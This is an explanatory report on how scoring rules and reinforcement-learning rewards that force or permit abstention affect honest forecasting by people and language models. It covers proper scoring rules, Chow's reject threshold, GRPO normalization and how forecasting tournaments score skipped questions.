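# Forced commitment versus permitted silence as a training signal for honest forecasting

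## What do forced commitment and permitted silence mean?

A forecast is a statement about how an uncertain event will turn out. Meteorologists, intelligence analysts and entrants in prediction tournaments make forecasts, as have language models, the programs behind chatbots, in recent years. Whoever collects the forecasts must decide what happens when a forecaster would rather not give one. Under *forced commitment*, the forecaster must give an answer or a probability for every question and loses points for any omission. Under *permitted silence*, the forecaster may leave a question unanswered for a known penalty. When the score is also a training signal, this choice affects how forecasters learn to answer, because people adjust to feedback and training changes a language model in whatever way raises its score.

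A single project can use both regimes. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a mid-sized language model to put probabilities on yes/no questions from the prediction market Polymarket. During training, they gave any reply without a readable probability the worst possible score, the same as for being certain of the wrong outcome. When they tested the finished models, they scored a missing forecast as if it were 50%. Training therefore used forced commitment and testing used something close to permitted silence, though neither rule distinguished a garbled reply from a deliberate silence.

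### Four ways of not committing

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used language models to turn news articles into forecasting questions. Their sample question was who Ukraine's parliament would confirm as prime minister by 17 July 2025 (it chose Yulia Svyrydenko). Before the vote, a forecaster who didn't want to name anyone could have avoided doing so in several ways.

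The forecaster could *abstain* by saying "I don't know." Abstention here means withholding an answer because one is too unsure of it. The forecaster could also *hedge*, with a reply like "several figures have a serious chance", which hardly any outcome could prove wrong. It could *refuse* on the ground that it does not comment on politics, a policy that applies whatever the forecaster knows. Or it could *ask for clarification*, such as whether an acting prime minister counts or whose announcement settles the matter. Chandak and colleagues leave little room for that, because each of their questions comes with a resolution date, a source that settles it and the required form of the answer.

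People hedge with numbers too. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, recalls leading his mathematics department's football forecasting tournament with a few games to go. To make sure he could not lose, he submitted much more cautious probabilities than the ones he had calculated. This was a hedge because his entries differed from his estimates; a forecaster who says 50% and believes it is not hedging. Meteorologists use the word more broadly. Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, apply it to any forecast that differs from the forecaster's true belief, including an exaggerated one. The narrower sense, moving towards a safe middle value, is the useful one when the alternative is silence.

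Research on language models often groups most of this under the label "abstention". *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines abstention as refusing to answer, whether because nobody could answer the query, because the model is not confident enough, or because answering would conflict with human values. The automatic judge in *AbstentionBench* (2025), a set of tests for language models, counts both admissions of ignorance and replies that point out a fault in the question as abstentions. Abstention rates from different studies therefore do not always measure the same behaviour.

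Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, argues that capability benchmarks should credit only abstention due to low confidence and leave policy refusals to safety tests. The distinction also matters in training, because a trainer who rewards "I don't know" but cannot tell it from "I'm not allowed to say" will end up rewarding both. The training behind *Abstain-R1* (2026), a small model, rewarded both declining an unanswerable question and correctly explaining what the question lacked.

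### An answer and a probability

A question about who will get a job can require only a name, such as "Svyrydenko", or a name with a probability, such as "Svyrydenko, 30%". A forecaster who must give only a name will give the most likely one, even at 30%, and the reader cannot tell that guess from near-certainty. The forecaster thinks somebody else will probably get the job but has no way to convey it.

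Chandak and colleagues ask their models for a best guess and the probability that it is right. Under their scoring rule, a probability of zero scores zero whatever the guess. A model with no idea of the answer can therefore provide both and still be truthful.

Requiring a probability on a yes/no question removes most of the pressure to bluff, because an unsure forecaster can answer 50%. But a forecaster who has examined a fair coin and one asked about a country they have never heard of may both answer 50%. Letting forecasters say "I don't know" would distinguish the two cases.

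### Ten days of rain

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) gives the example of a weather forecaster, who is well calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%. Calibration is a weaker virtue than it sounds. For example, two forecasters, Ruth and Omar, might cover the same ten days, three of them wet. Ruth knows only how often it rains in her town, while Omar looks at the sky.

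| Days | Weather | Ruth's chance of rain | Omar's chance of rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | dry | 30% | 10% |
| 7–9 | rain | 30% | 80% |
| 10 | dry | 30% | 80% |

Ruth is perfectly calibrated. She gave a 30% chance ten times and it rained three times. She is also useless to anyone deciding which day to take an umbrella, and Dawid notes that a forecaster who always quotes the long-run frequency of rain would pass the calibration test without thereby being good. Omar's calibration is slightly off: it never rained on his 10% days, and it rained on 75% of his 80% days. But he can tell likely rain from unlikely rain, an ability that forecasters call *resolution*. (Ten days are far too few to establish anyone's calibration. They are enough for the arithmetic.)

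The *Brier score* reflects both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with rain coded as 1 and dry weather as 0, so lower is better. Each of Omar's six dry days at 10% adds 0.1² = 0.01. Each of the three wet days adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and the day on which he wrongly expected rain adds 0.8² = 0.64. The total is 0.06 + 0.12 + 0.64 = 0.82, so his score over ten days is 0.082. Ruth's score, calculated the same way, is 0.21.

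MacKay explains how to split such a score into parts. Omar's 0.082 is 0.21 − 0.135 + 0.007. The 0.21 depends only on how often it rained, so no forecaster can change it. The 0.135 is Omar's credit for resolution, and the 0.007 is his penalty for imperfect calibration. Ruth has neither a credit nor a penalty. A model's Brier score can thus improve while its calibration stays the same or gets worse. For this reason, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* against reading a better Brier score as better calibration.

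The score is named after Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) worked through an example of ten real forecasts in which it also rained three times. Those forecasts scored 0.19, whereas a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42. Brier added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his figures are double what the scale above would give.

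Suppose Ruth and Omar now answer "rain" or "dry" instead of giving probabilities, and each abstains unless more than 85% sure. That 85% is a *confidence threshold*, the probability of being correct above which answering has a higher expected score than abstaining. *Coverage* is the share of questions that receive an answer, and *selective risk* is the error rate among the questions answered.

Without abstention, both have 100% coverage. Omar is wrong once, a risk of 10%, and Ruth, who answers "dry" every day, is wrong three times, a risk of 30%. With the threshold, Omar answers only on the six days when he is 90% sure of dry weather. His coverage drops to 60% and his selective risk to zero, but he gives no warning of rain on any of the three wet days. Ruth is never more than 70% sure, so she never answers. Her coverage is zero and her selective risk is zero divided by zero, which is undefined,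 as Terven and colleagues note of any forecaster who always abstains.

### How reinforcement learning trains a language model

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by rewarding its replies. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced, the model answers the same prompt several times and the trainer compares each reply's reward with the group's average. The update makes above-average replies more likely and below-average ones less likely. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives the example of eight attempts at a maths problem. If two are right and earn 1 while six are wrong and earn 0, the average is 0.25, so the right replies are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing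 from the prompt. Whether an "I don't know" becomes more likely depends on the other replies in the group. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. In a group with six wrong answers and one right one, the abstention is 0.625 above the average and becomes more likely, but in a group with six right answers and one wrong one, it is 0.625 below and becomes less likely.

Shao and colleagues also divide each difference by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely its rewards spread. This step is optional and can harm forecasting. Suppose an event does not happen, and in a group of four replies, three put it at 10% and one at 20%. Their Brier penalties are 0.01 and 0.04, a gap of 0.03. In another group, three replies put the event at 50% and one at 100%, for penalties of 0.25 and 1, a gap 25 times as wide. The standard deviation is also 25 times as large,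 so after the division, training discourages the 100% forecast exactly as much as the 20% one. Turtel and colleagues argue on these grounds that the division can encourage overconfidence. Chandak and colleagues also leave it out, to keep updates stable when rewards differ little. Liu and colleagues (2025) object more generally, in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, that the division weights questions unevenly according to their difficulty.

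### Honesty, and the trouble with checking silence

Throughout this report, a forecast is *honest* when it matches what the forecaster believes. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, calls this consistency and distinguishes it from quality, the match between forecasts and events, and from value, the benefit to people who act on the forecasts. An honest forecaster can still be badly wrong. Calibration doesn't require honesty either. If Omar had formed his own view from the sky but copied Ruth's 30% every day, he would have been perfectly calibrated, though none of his ten forecasts would have matched his belief.

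A bad scoring rule can reward forecasters for overstating their confidence. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, imagines a forecaster called Skylar who thinks tomorrow has a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain. If her pay equals the probability she gave to the weather that occurs, she can expect 0.54 for reporting her true beliefs and 0.70 for claiming to be certain of sun. The Brier score removes this incentive because it is a *proper scoring rule*, which means forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they actually believe.

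Researchers can use more than one measure as a stand-in for a language model's "belief". One is *verbalized confidence*, the probability the model writes beside its answer. Terven and colleagues instead ask the model whether a proposed answer is correct and measure how strongly it favours the word "True" over "False". The two numbers may differ, so a finding about honesty depends partly on which one the researchers treat as the belief.

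Silence is harder to check than a forecast. Once the outcomes are known, a few hundred forecasts of 80% will show whether the predicted events happen about 80% of the time, but an abstention gives no probability to compare with the outcome. When Omar abstains under the 85% rule, he may be 84% sure, have no idea, or know the answer and prefer to keep it to himself. Ravikumar makes a related complaint about benchmarks that give abstentions and errors the same zero, because nobody can tell an apt abstention from a failure by looking at the score.

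A partial remedy is to require the forecaster to answer every question but keep some of the answers hidden. Terven and colleagues do this in part of their work. The model produces a best short answer to each question, a separate scoring step decides whether to release it, and the researchers can grade the answers that stayed hidden. Otherwise, allowing silence removes some of the evidence of whether the forecaster is calibrated and some of the feedback it could learn from. How large these losses are, and whether the option of silence justifies them, may well depend on whether the forecaster would otherwise have to name an answer or give a probability.

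## When does a scoring rule make silence pay?

Silence is the better choice when it scores more than the forecaster can expect from answering. The simplest case is a question with one right answer, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0 and an abstention earns t, a number between 0 and 1 that the scorer announces in advance. Kalai and colleagues proposed this rule for testing language models, and Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tried it on a range of open models.

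### A single threshold

Let p be the forecaster's probability that their best answer is correct. Answering earns p points on average, while abstaining always earns t points. The forecaster should therefore answer if p is above t and abstain if p is below it, which makes the confidence threshold equal to the points for abstaining.

Training rewards for language models usually look different, with 0 for an abstention and a penalty for an error, but the game underneath is the same. Subtract t from all three payoffs and they become 1 − t for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −t for a wrong answer. Divide by 1 − t and they become 1, 0 and −t/(1 − t). Neither step changes which option is better. As He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, work out, the expected payoff from answering is now

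p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is above t. The same algebra works backwards: if a wrong answer costs λ points, the threshold is λ/(1 + λ).

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected payoff from an answer that is 80% likely to be correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1 |
| 0.99 | 99 | −19 |

At t = 0, a wrong answer scores zero, the same as silence, so guessing can't lower a forecaster's score. Even an answer with a 1% chance of being correct has an expected score of 0.01. An exam marked this way gives nobody a reason to choose "don't know", even if every question offers it. At t = 0.75, a forecaster who is 60% sure has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 from answering, and should stay silent despite thinking the answer is probably right.

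The rule is usually named after C. K. Chow, who worked on pattern recognition, where a machine sorting images into classes, for example, can "reject" doubtful ones. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best rule for rejection. The penalty is usually written as 1 for an error, c for a rejection and 0 for a correct answer. Answering then has an expected penalty of 1 − p, so it is better than rejecting when p is above 1 − c, which means c equals 1 − t. On a yes/no question, the forecaster stays silent within a middle band of probabilities. If c is 0.2, the forecaster answers "yes" when the probability of yes is above 80%, "no" when it is below 20%, and nothing in between. If c is 0.5 or more, the band disappears, because one of the two answers always has at least a 50% chance of being correct.

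A forecaster who follows Chow's rule with accurate probabilities can expect to be right on at least a share t of the questions they answer, since each of those answers has a better chance than t. But a forecaster can also reach that accuracy while breaking the rule, so accuracy among answered questions is a weak test of whether they are using the threshold properly. With t = 0.75, for example, someone might answer one question at 95% and another at 60%. Their expected accuracy is 77.5%, which is above the threshold, but the 60% answer lowers their expected total score from 0.8 to 0.2.

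Everything above also assumes that p is accurate, which Chow's rule does not by itself ensure. If a forecaster says 90% about answers that are right 70% of the time, then at t = 0.75 they will answer and lose an average of 0.2 points per question. If they say 70% about answers that are right 90% of the time, they will abstain and forgo an average gain of 0.6 points per question. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention*, make this objection to thresholds on a classifier's confidence, and train a separate "rejector" to decide when to abstain. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) notes that good probabilities are hard to obtain, especially from deep neural networks.

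### Why honesty gives the best Brier score

The proof that the Brier score is proper, so that forecasters do best by reporting their true beliefs, takes a few lines. Suppose a forecaster believes that rain has probability p and reports q. The loss is (1 − q)² if it rains and q² if it stays dry, so the expected loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster's report does not affect p(1 − p). The other term, (q − p)², is zero when the report q equals the belief p and positive otherwise, so an honest report is the only one that minimizes expected loss. Someone who believes 30% expects a loss of 0.21 from reporting 30%, 0.25 from reporting 50% and 0.30 from reporting 0%.

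*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a scoring rule *strictly proper* if the honest report is the unique best one. A rule that is merely proper allows other reports to tie with it. A flat fee is proper but not strictly proper, because a forecaster earns the same amount whether or not the report is honest.

Squaring the errors matters because a loss equal to the plain distance between forecast and outcome would reward exaggeration, much as Skylar's pay rewarded her for claiming to be certain of sun. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, gives an example where plain distance even favours an impossible forecast. One ball is drawn at random from an urn holding a red, a green and a blue ball. A forecaster who gives each colour a probability of 1/3 has a total distance of 4/3 from the truth, whichever ball is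 drawn. A forecaster who gives every colour zero, which cannot be right, has a total distance of only 1. With squared errors, the totals are 2/3 and 1, so the sensible forecast has the lower loss.

The Brier score is one of infinitely many strictly proper rules, and Leonard Savage's 1971 work gives a method for constructing all of them. The method starts with a curve showing an honest forecaster's expected score at each belief p, with higher scores better. For the Brier score with its sign reversed, this curve is p² − p, which is zero at both ends and falls to −0.25 in the middle. The tangent to the curve at the reported probability q gives the score for each outcome. Its height at p = 1 is the score if the event happens, and its height at p = 0 is the score if it doesn't. For p² − p, these heights are −(1 − q)² and −q², which are the Brier scores with their sign reversed.

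Neyman explains geometrically why the recipe works. If a forecaster believes p but reports q, their expected score is the height at p of the line tangent to the curve at q. If they report p honestly, it is the height of the curve at p. A strictly convex (upward-bending) curve lies above its tangent lines except where they touch, so honesty scores better, and the gap between curve and line is how much expected score the forecaster loses by lying. Gneiting and Raftery give the rigorous version, in which every strictly convex curve yields a strictly proper rule and, under mild conditions, every strictly proper rule comes from a strictly convex curve.

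### Every threshold at once

Choosing whether to answer or abstain is closely related to giving a probability. The link comes from the middle version of the game, which scores a correct answer 1 − t, an abstention 0 and an error −t. Let y be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, so that answering scores y − t.

Suppose a forecaster gives an answer with a reported probability q, and the scorer plays the game on their behalf at every threshold from 0 to 1. At thresholds below q the scorer submits the answer, and at thresholds above q the scorer abstains. Twice the total payoff is

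2∫₀^q (y − t) dt = 2qy − q².

Because y is either 0 or 1, y² equals y, so the right-hand side equals y − (q − y)², which is one point for a correct answer minus the Brier loss on the reported probability. In an appendix, He and colleagues derive this to show that their abstention reward and the reward of RLCR, a method for training models to state their confidence, measure the same thing at different thresholds.

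Levinstein describes a bet that makes the integral easier to picture. A ticket pays $2 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, and the seller picks its price at random between $0 and $2. A buyer who thinks the event has probability q should buy whenever the price is below 2q dollars. The buyer's profit, averaged over the possible prices, is 2qy − q² dollars. Reporting a probability under the Brier score is equivalent to deciding in advance whether to buy at each possible price.

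This also explains why exaggeration lowers the expected score. Someone who believes 70% and reports 70% expects a score of 0.49. If they report 90%, they also enter all the games with thresholds between 0.7 and 0.9, where an answer with a 70% chance of being right loses on average. Those expected losses add up to 0.04, which is (0.9 − 0.7)², the penalty from the earlier proof.

The Brier score gives every threshold equal weight. Other proper rules use other weights, and the statistician Mark Schervish proved in 1989 that, apart from technical exceptions, every proper rule for a yes/no event is a weighted sum of threshold games. One direction is easy. Honesty is a best strategy in each game, so it is a best strategy in any sum of them. For the other direction, *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) gives a short proof for smooth rules. Write S₁(q) for the score when the event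 happens and S₀(q) for the score when it doesn't. If the rule is proper, a forecaster who believes t cannot gain by nudging the report away from t, so the slopes must satisfy

t × S₁′(t) + (1 − t) × S₀′(t) = 0.

It follows that S₁′(t)/(1 − t) and −S₀′(t)/t have the same value, which we call m(t). Moving a report up past t gains (1 − t) × m(t) if the event happens and loses t × m(t) if it doesn't. These are the payoffs of the threshold game at t, multiplied by m(t).

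For the Brier score, m(t) is 2 everywhere. For the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome, m(t) is 1/(t(1 − t)), or 4 at a threshold of 50% and about 101 at 99%. The scaling of the abstention game matters for the same reason. If the scorer keeps the penalty of t/(1 − t) and adds up the scores over all thresholds, a correct answer scores q and a wrong one scores q + ln(1 − q). This rule is still proper, but a wrong answer given with complete certainty scores negative infinity.

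Levinstein interprets the weights as reflecting which decisions the probability will be used for. In his example, Alice loses 1 if she carries an umbrella in the rain, 2 if she carries it on a dry day, 4 if it rains and she has left it at home, and nothing if she leaves it at home and the day is dry. She should take it when the chance of rain is above 40%. For this decision, all that matters is whether her forecast is above or below 40%. Someone buying fire insurance cares a lot about the difference between 1% and 0.01%, so a rule with more weight near zero would suit them better.

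A forecaster who must name an answer, with no credit for silence, is tested only at the threshold t = 0. Permitting silence for a fixed score tests the forecaster at a different threshold, and requiring a probability tests it at all of them. At t = 0.75, an abstention therefore shows only that p is at most 0.75, and an answer shows only that p is at least 0.75. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) treats this as an advantage, because a system that only has to apply Chow's rule need not work out whether a probability is 0.88 or 0.96 when the threshold is 0.8. It is a drawback for training good probabilities, since the reward gives the system no reason to learn the difference.

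A scorer can recover some of the lost information by varying the score for silence, which changes the probability threshold below which the forecaster declines to answer. Suppose a forecaster declines 30% of questions when the threshold is 0.8 and 40% when it is 0.9. The additional 10% of questions must have probabilities between 0.8 and 0.9, so if those probabilities are accurate, the forecaster's answers to them would be wrong on 1% to 2% of all questions. Chow showed that the error rate at any threshold can be calculated this way from how often the forecaster declines at different thresholds, without anyone marking the answers. But the calculation assumes the probabilities are accurate, so it can't be used to test whether they are.

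### The price of silence on a yes/no event

Suppose a forecaster can either give a probability for a yes/no event and take the usual Brier loss, or say nothing and take a fixed penalty. As proved earlier, an honest forecaster who believes the event has probability p expects a Brier loss of p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p = 50%. With a penalty of 0.25, silence therefore never has a lower expected loss than an honest forecast, and the two are equal only when p is exactly 50%. With a lower penalty s, silence has the lower expected loss whenever p(1 − p) is greater than s, that is, when p is between (1 − √(1 − 4s))/2 and (1 + √(1 − 4s))/2.

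| Charge for silence | Beliefs at which silence wins |
|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | none |
| 0.21 | between 30% and 70% |
| 0.16 | between 20% and 80% |
| 0.09 | between 10% and 90% |
| 0 | anything short of certainty |

A small change in the charge for silence has a large effect. Lowering it from 0.25 to 0.21 gives forecasters a reason to skip every question on which their forecast would fall between 30% and 70%. The next section covers how real tournaments set the charge.

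Allowing silence changes which questions forecasters answer, but it gives them no reason to lie when they do answer. Once a forecaster has decided to give a probability, the penalty for silence is no longer relevant, and (q − p)² is still smallest when the forecast is honest. Omar, the weather forecaster who gave a 10% chance of rain on six days and 80% on four, would expect losses of 0.09 and 0.16 on the two kinds of day. If the penalty for silence were 0.15, he would forecast only on the six 10% days, the same ones as under the 85% rule. His average Brier loss on the forecasts he gave would fall from 0.082 to 0.01 without any improvement in his forecasting.

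Allowing silence at a penalty of 0.16 adds a flat line at −0.16 to the graph of Savage's curve, and the forecaster gets whichever is higher, the line or the curve. The result still bends upwards or runs straight everywhere, so the combined rule is proper. It is no longer strictly proper, because the forecaster stays silent at every belief between 20% and 80%. All the weight that the Brier score spread over thresholds between 0.2 and 0.8 has moved to those two end points, half to each. The forecaster therefore has a stronger reason than before to know whether an event's chance is above or below 80%, but no reason to know whether it is 35% or 65%.

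These calculations leave out the work of forming a belief. If the penalty for silence is 0.25, an honest forecast of p reduces the expected penalty by 0.25 − p(1 − p) = (p − 0.5)². For a belief of 60%, this is 0.01. Although silence never has a better expected score than an honest forecast, a forecaster who needs an evening's reading to get from no idea to 60% may well prefer to stay silent and accept the penalty.

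*Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) studies forecasters who must pay to learn something before they report. Suppose research would move a forecaster from 50% to either 75% or 25%. If the payment is 1 minus the Brier loss, the research raises the expected payment from 0.75 to 0.8125, a gain of 0.0625. A cruder rule that pays 1 for naming the right side and 0 for the wrong one raises it from 0.5 to 0.75, a gain of 0.25. The paper describes earlier work on the case where payments must stay within fixed bounds and the scorer knows what sort of evidence the research would produce. That work found that the strongest incentive to do the research comes from a single threshold game, in which the expected payment, plotted against the forecaster's belief, forms a V with its point at the starting belief. So the rule that elicits the most detailed forecast does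 not always give the strongest incentive to do the research.

Economists treat willingness to forecast as a separate condition from honesty. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011), a payment rule satisfies *weak participation* if a truthful expert never expects to lose money, whatever they believe. Charging experts their Brier loss fails this test, because a truthful expert who is less than certain expects to lose money. Paying 0.25 for each forecast before subtracting the loss is just enough to pass it, and affects the choice between forecasting and silence in the same way as charging 0.25 for silence.

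*Strong participation* covers experts with a stake in what happens next. An engineer whose job depends on a project might think it has a 40% chance of failing and know that the manager will go ahead unless somebody objects. Even under a proper rule with a generous fee, the engineer may be better off saying nothing. To get a forecast, the manager would have to pay at least as much as the engineer expects to gain from silence.

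### Forecasters who dislike risk

So far the forecaster has cared only about the average score. People paid for their forecasts often care about risk too, and this can undo the Brier score's guarantee of honesty. In Liu and Saona's example, an investor pays an analyst 100 × (1 − Brier loss) for a forecast of whether a project will succeed. The analyst believes the project has a 75% chance of success. An honest report pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, an average of 81.25. A report of 50% pays 75 either way. An analyst who dislikes risk enough will report 50%.

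Milder risk aversion distorts the report less. Suppose the analyst values money by its square root, so that going from 0 to 25 feels as good as going from 25 to 100. Their best report is then about 69%, which pays either 90.6 or 51.8. They value that gamble the same as a certain 79.9, so they will stay silent if silence pays a certain 81 (a Brier charge of 0.19). An analyst who cared only about the average payment would still speak, because an honest report pays 81.25 on average.

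Risk aversion therefore widens the range of beliefs at which a forecaster prefers silence. Whether that is bad for honesty depends on what the silence replaces. At a charge of 0.25, silence pays the same 75 as a report of 50%, so hedging remains just as attractive. At a charge of 0.19, the investor loses a forecast, but that forecast would have been shaded toward 50%, and a missing forecast is easier to notice than a 69% that should have been 75%.

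A scorer who knows how the forecaster feels about risk can restore honesty by changing the payments. For the square-root analyst, the investor could pay 100 times the square of (1 − Brier loss). The analyst's square root cancels the square, so they value each payment in proportion to the ordinary score, and honesty is best again. Liu and Saona work out the corresponding condition for forecasters with exponential utility, a standard model in which a single number measures dislike of risk. In both cases, a wrong guess about the forecaster's attitude to risk brings back some of the distortion.

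The scorer could instead look for a rule that works for any degree of risk aversion, but few exist. Liu and Saona show that for exponential utility, such a rule must either ignore the report or pay one fixed amount when the side reported as more likely wins and a smaller fixed amount when it loses. The only exception is some freedom in how to treat reports of complete certainty. The second kind of rule amounts to a forced answer, since the scorer learns only which side of 50% the belief is on.

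Lotteries avoid this limit, as Nicolas Lambert found in 2011 for a wider class of forecasters. The investor offers a single prize and turns the score into a chance of winning it, so that a forecast of 75% gives a 93.75% chance if the project succeeds and a 43.75% chance if it fails. With only one prize, everybody prefers a higher chance of winning, however they feel about risk. For an analyst who is 75% sure, an honest forecast gives an 81.25% chance overall, so even the most cautious one will choose it over silence that gives an 81% chance of the same prize.

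## How do forecasting tournaments score a missing forecast?

In a tournament with ten yes/no questions that ranks forecasters by their average Brier score, a forecaster might be 95% sure of the answer to five questions and 60% sure of the answer to the other five, with both figures accurate. Each 95% forecast has an expected loss of 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, and each 60% forecast has an expected loss of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Answering all ten questions gives an expected average loss of about 0.144, while answering only the five easy ones gives about 0.048. The forecaster can therefore cut their expected average loss to a third by skipping the harder questions, but the organiser learns nothing about their skill from that improvement.

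The forecaster is honest throughout, and the Brier score is still proper on each question. But the average covers only the answered questions, so skipping a question has the same effect on it as answering and scoring exactly the current average. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove that a forecaster whose average is p(1 − p) should skip every question with a probability between p and 1 − p, even if they know that probability exactly. With an average of 0.0475, they should skip every question between 5% and 95%. Any forecast between 22% and 78% would worsen that average whatever the outcome. For example, a 60% forecast that turns out right still adds a loss of 0.16. Skipping a hard question also leaves a lower average for the next forecast to beat.

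Dharmarathne, Hanea and Robinson note in *Improving the Computation of Brier Scores for Evaluating Expert-Elicited Judgements* (2021) that experts very often answer only the questions they feel comfortable with, which makes their scores hard to compare.

### Filling the gaps

The most direct way to prevent missing forecasts is to require a forecast on every question. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, did this in its Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) tournament, which posed hundreds of geopolitical questions over four years. Each team had to update its forecast on every open question every day (Merkle and Hartman, 2018, *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*). IARPA averaged the daily Brier scores within each question, then averaged across questions, so a question that stayed open for months counted the same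 as one that closed within a week.

A complete record also makes calibration easier to measure. Merkle and Hartman's method for splitting these scores into calibration and resolution doesn't work directly when forecasters answer different questions or choose when to answer, so an analyst must first fill the gaps or use a statistical model that accounts for them.

The daily requirement applied to the teams, but individual volunteers could skip questions. Participants in the Good Judgment Project, the team that won the tournament, recall that a volunteer who skipped a question received the median score of the group members who had answered it. ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasters, counts a missing forecast as 50%, according to *The copier line*, an outside analysis of its scoring. ForecastBench also requires models to answer at least 95% of the questions to appear on its leaderboard.

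These rules have different effects on the forecaster with five easy and five hard questions. The table assumes that everyone else holds the same beliefs, so the forecaster has no advantage over the group.

| Treatment of a skipped question | Expected average if the forecaster skips the five 60% questions | Expected average if the forecaster skips the five 95% questions |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it out of the average | 0.048 | 0.240 |
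| Enter 50% | 0.149 | 0.245 |
| Enter the group's median score | about 0.144 | about 0.144 |

Answering every question gives a score of 0.144, so neither method of filling gaps rewards skipping the hard ones. If the tournament enters 50% for a missing forecast, the forecaster gets a penalty of 0.25, and skipping never has a better expected score than answering honestly. The difference can be small, since skipping a question the forecaster would put at 60% worsens the expected score by only 0.01. If the tournament enters the group's median instead, forecasters have a reason to skip any question, easy or hard, on which they expect to do worse than their peers. Under both rules, forecasters who answer still get their best expected score by reporting what they believe.

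Dharmarathne and colleagues recommend multiple imputation, which fills in each missing forecast several times with plausible values and carries the resulting uncertainty into the final score. This helps analysts compare experts fairly, but no imputation method can recover what an expert thought about a question they skipped.

Another remedy is to adjust for difficulty. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov, 2023) describes adjustments ranging from simple rescaling to models that estimate each question's difficulty and each forecaster's skill together. ForecastBench subtracts a question's estimated difficulty from the Brier score and adds back the average difficulty of all questions (*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, 2026). Suppose the easy questions have a difficulty of 0.0475 and the hard ones 0.24, for an average of 0.144. A forecaster who answers only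 the easy ones and scores 0.0475 on them gets an adjusted score of 0.0475 − 0.0475 + 0.144 = 0.144, so selecting them gains nothing. Errors in the difficulty estimates carry over into the adjusted scores.

None of this evidence isolates the effect of compulsory answering on accuracy. Every ACE team faced the same requirement, so there was no comparison group. The Good Judgment Project attributed its success to choosing good forecasters, training them, putting them in teams and combining their forecasts well.

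### Silence as agreement with the crowd

Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, runs on software from Cultivate Labs. The software typically uses a relative score, which is the forecaster's Brier score minus the crowd's, so a negative score means the forecaster did better than the crowd. Someone who doesn't answer a question gets no score on it, which has the same effect on a running total as matching the crowd.

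Ben Roesch, a developer at Cultivate Labs, defended this system in reply to an early version of Sempere and Lawsen's criticism. He argued that forecasters have a reason to answer where they can improve on the crowd, "which is exactly what we want", and that nobody needs to force them to answer the rest. He added that copying the crowd is pointless because staying silent gives the same result.

That last point depends on how the site calculates the crowd's score. Suppose two people forecast 20% and 60%, so their average forecast is 40%. If the event happens, they lose 0.64 and 0.16, an average of 0.40, while a copier who enters 40% loses 0.36. If it doesn't happen, they lose 0.04 and 0.36, an average of 0.20, and the copier loses 0.16. The copier beats the average of their scores by 0.04 either way, without knowing anything about the question. Roesch is right if the benchmark is the score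 of the crowd's combined forecast. But if it is the average of the individual scores, Sempere and Lawsen prove that copying the crowd's average forecast is never worse than silence, and better whenever the forecasts differ. They also say that copying slows the crowd's reaction to news, because people who copy on many questions tend not to update their forecasts.

The incentive to answer also depends on whether the site adds up relative scores or averages them. If it adds them up, forecasters gain by answering any question on which they expect to beat the crowd. If it averages them, a forecaster who usually beats the crowd by a lot should skip a question on which they would beat it by a little. Sempere gave the example of whether China's Three Gorges Dam would fail before October 2020. A forecaster who thought the chance was about zero, when the crowd said 3%, would have gained only 0.0018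 on the doubled Brier scale, far less than good forecasters usually gain, even though the difference between 0% and 3% matters a lot to people living below the dam. Sempere suggested multiplying the scores on important questions to fix this.

Lawsen worried instead that forecasters who correctly agree with the crowd earn nothing, even though they make the crowd's forecast more robust to later mistakes. Lawsen also said most people who think the crowd is badly wrong are badly wrong themselves, so a score that draws attention to disagreement may mislead them. Roesch accepted that the system had some imperfect incentives, but said that getting people to forecast at all was a much bigger problem.

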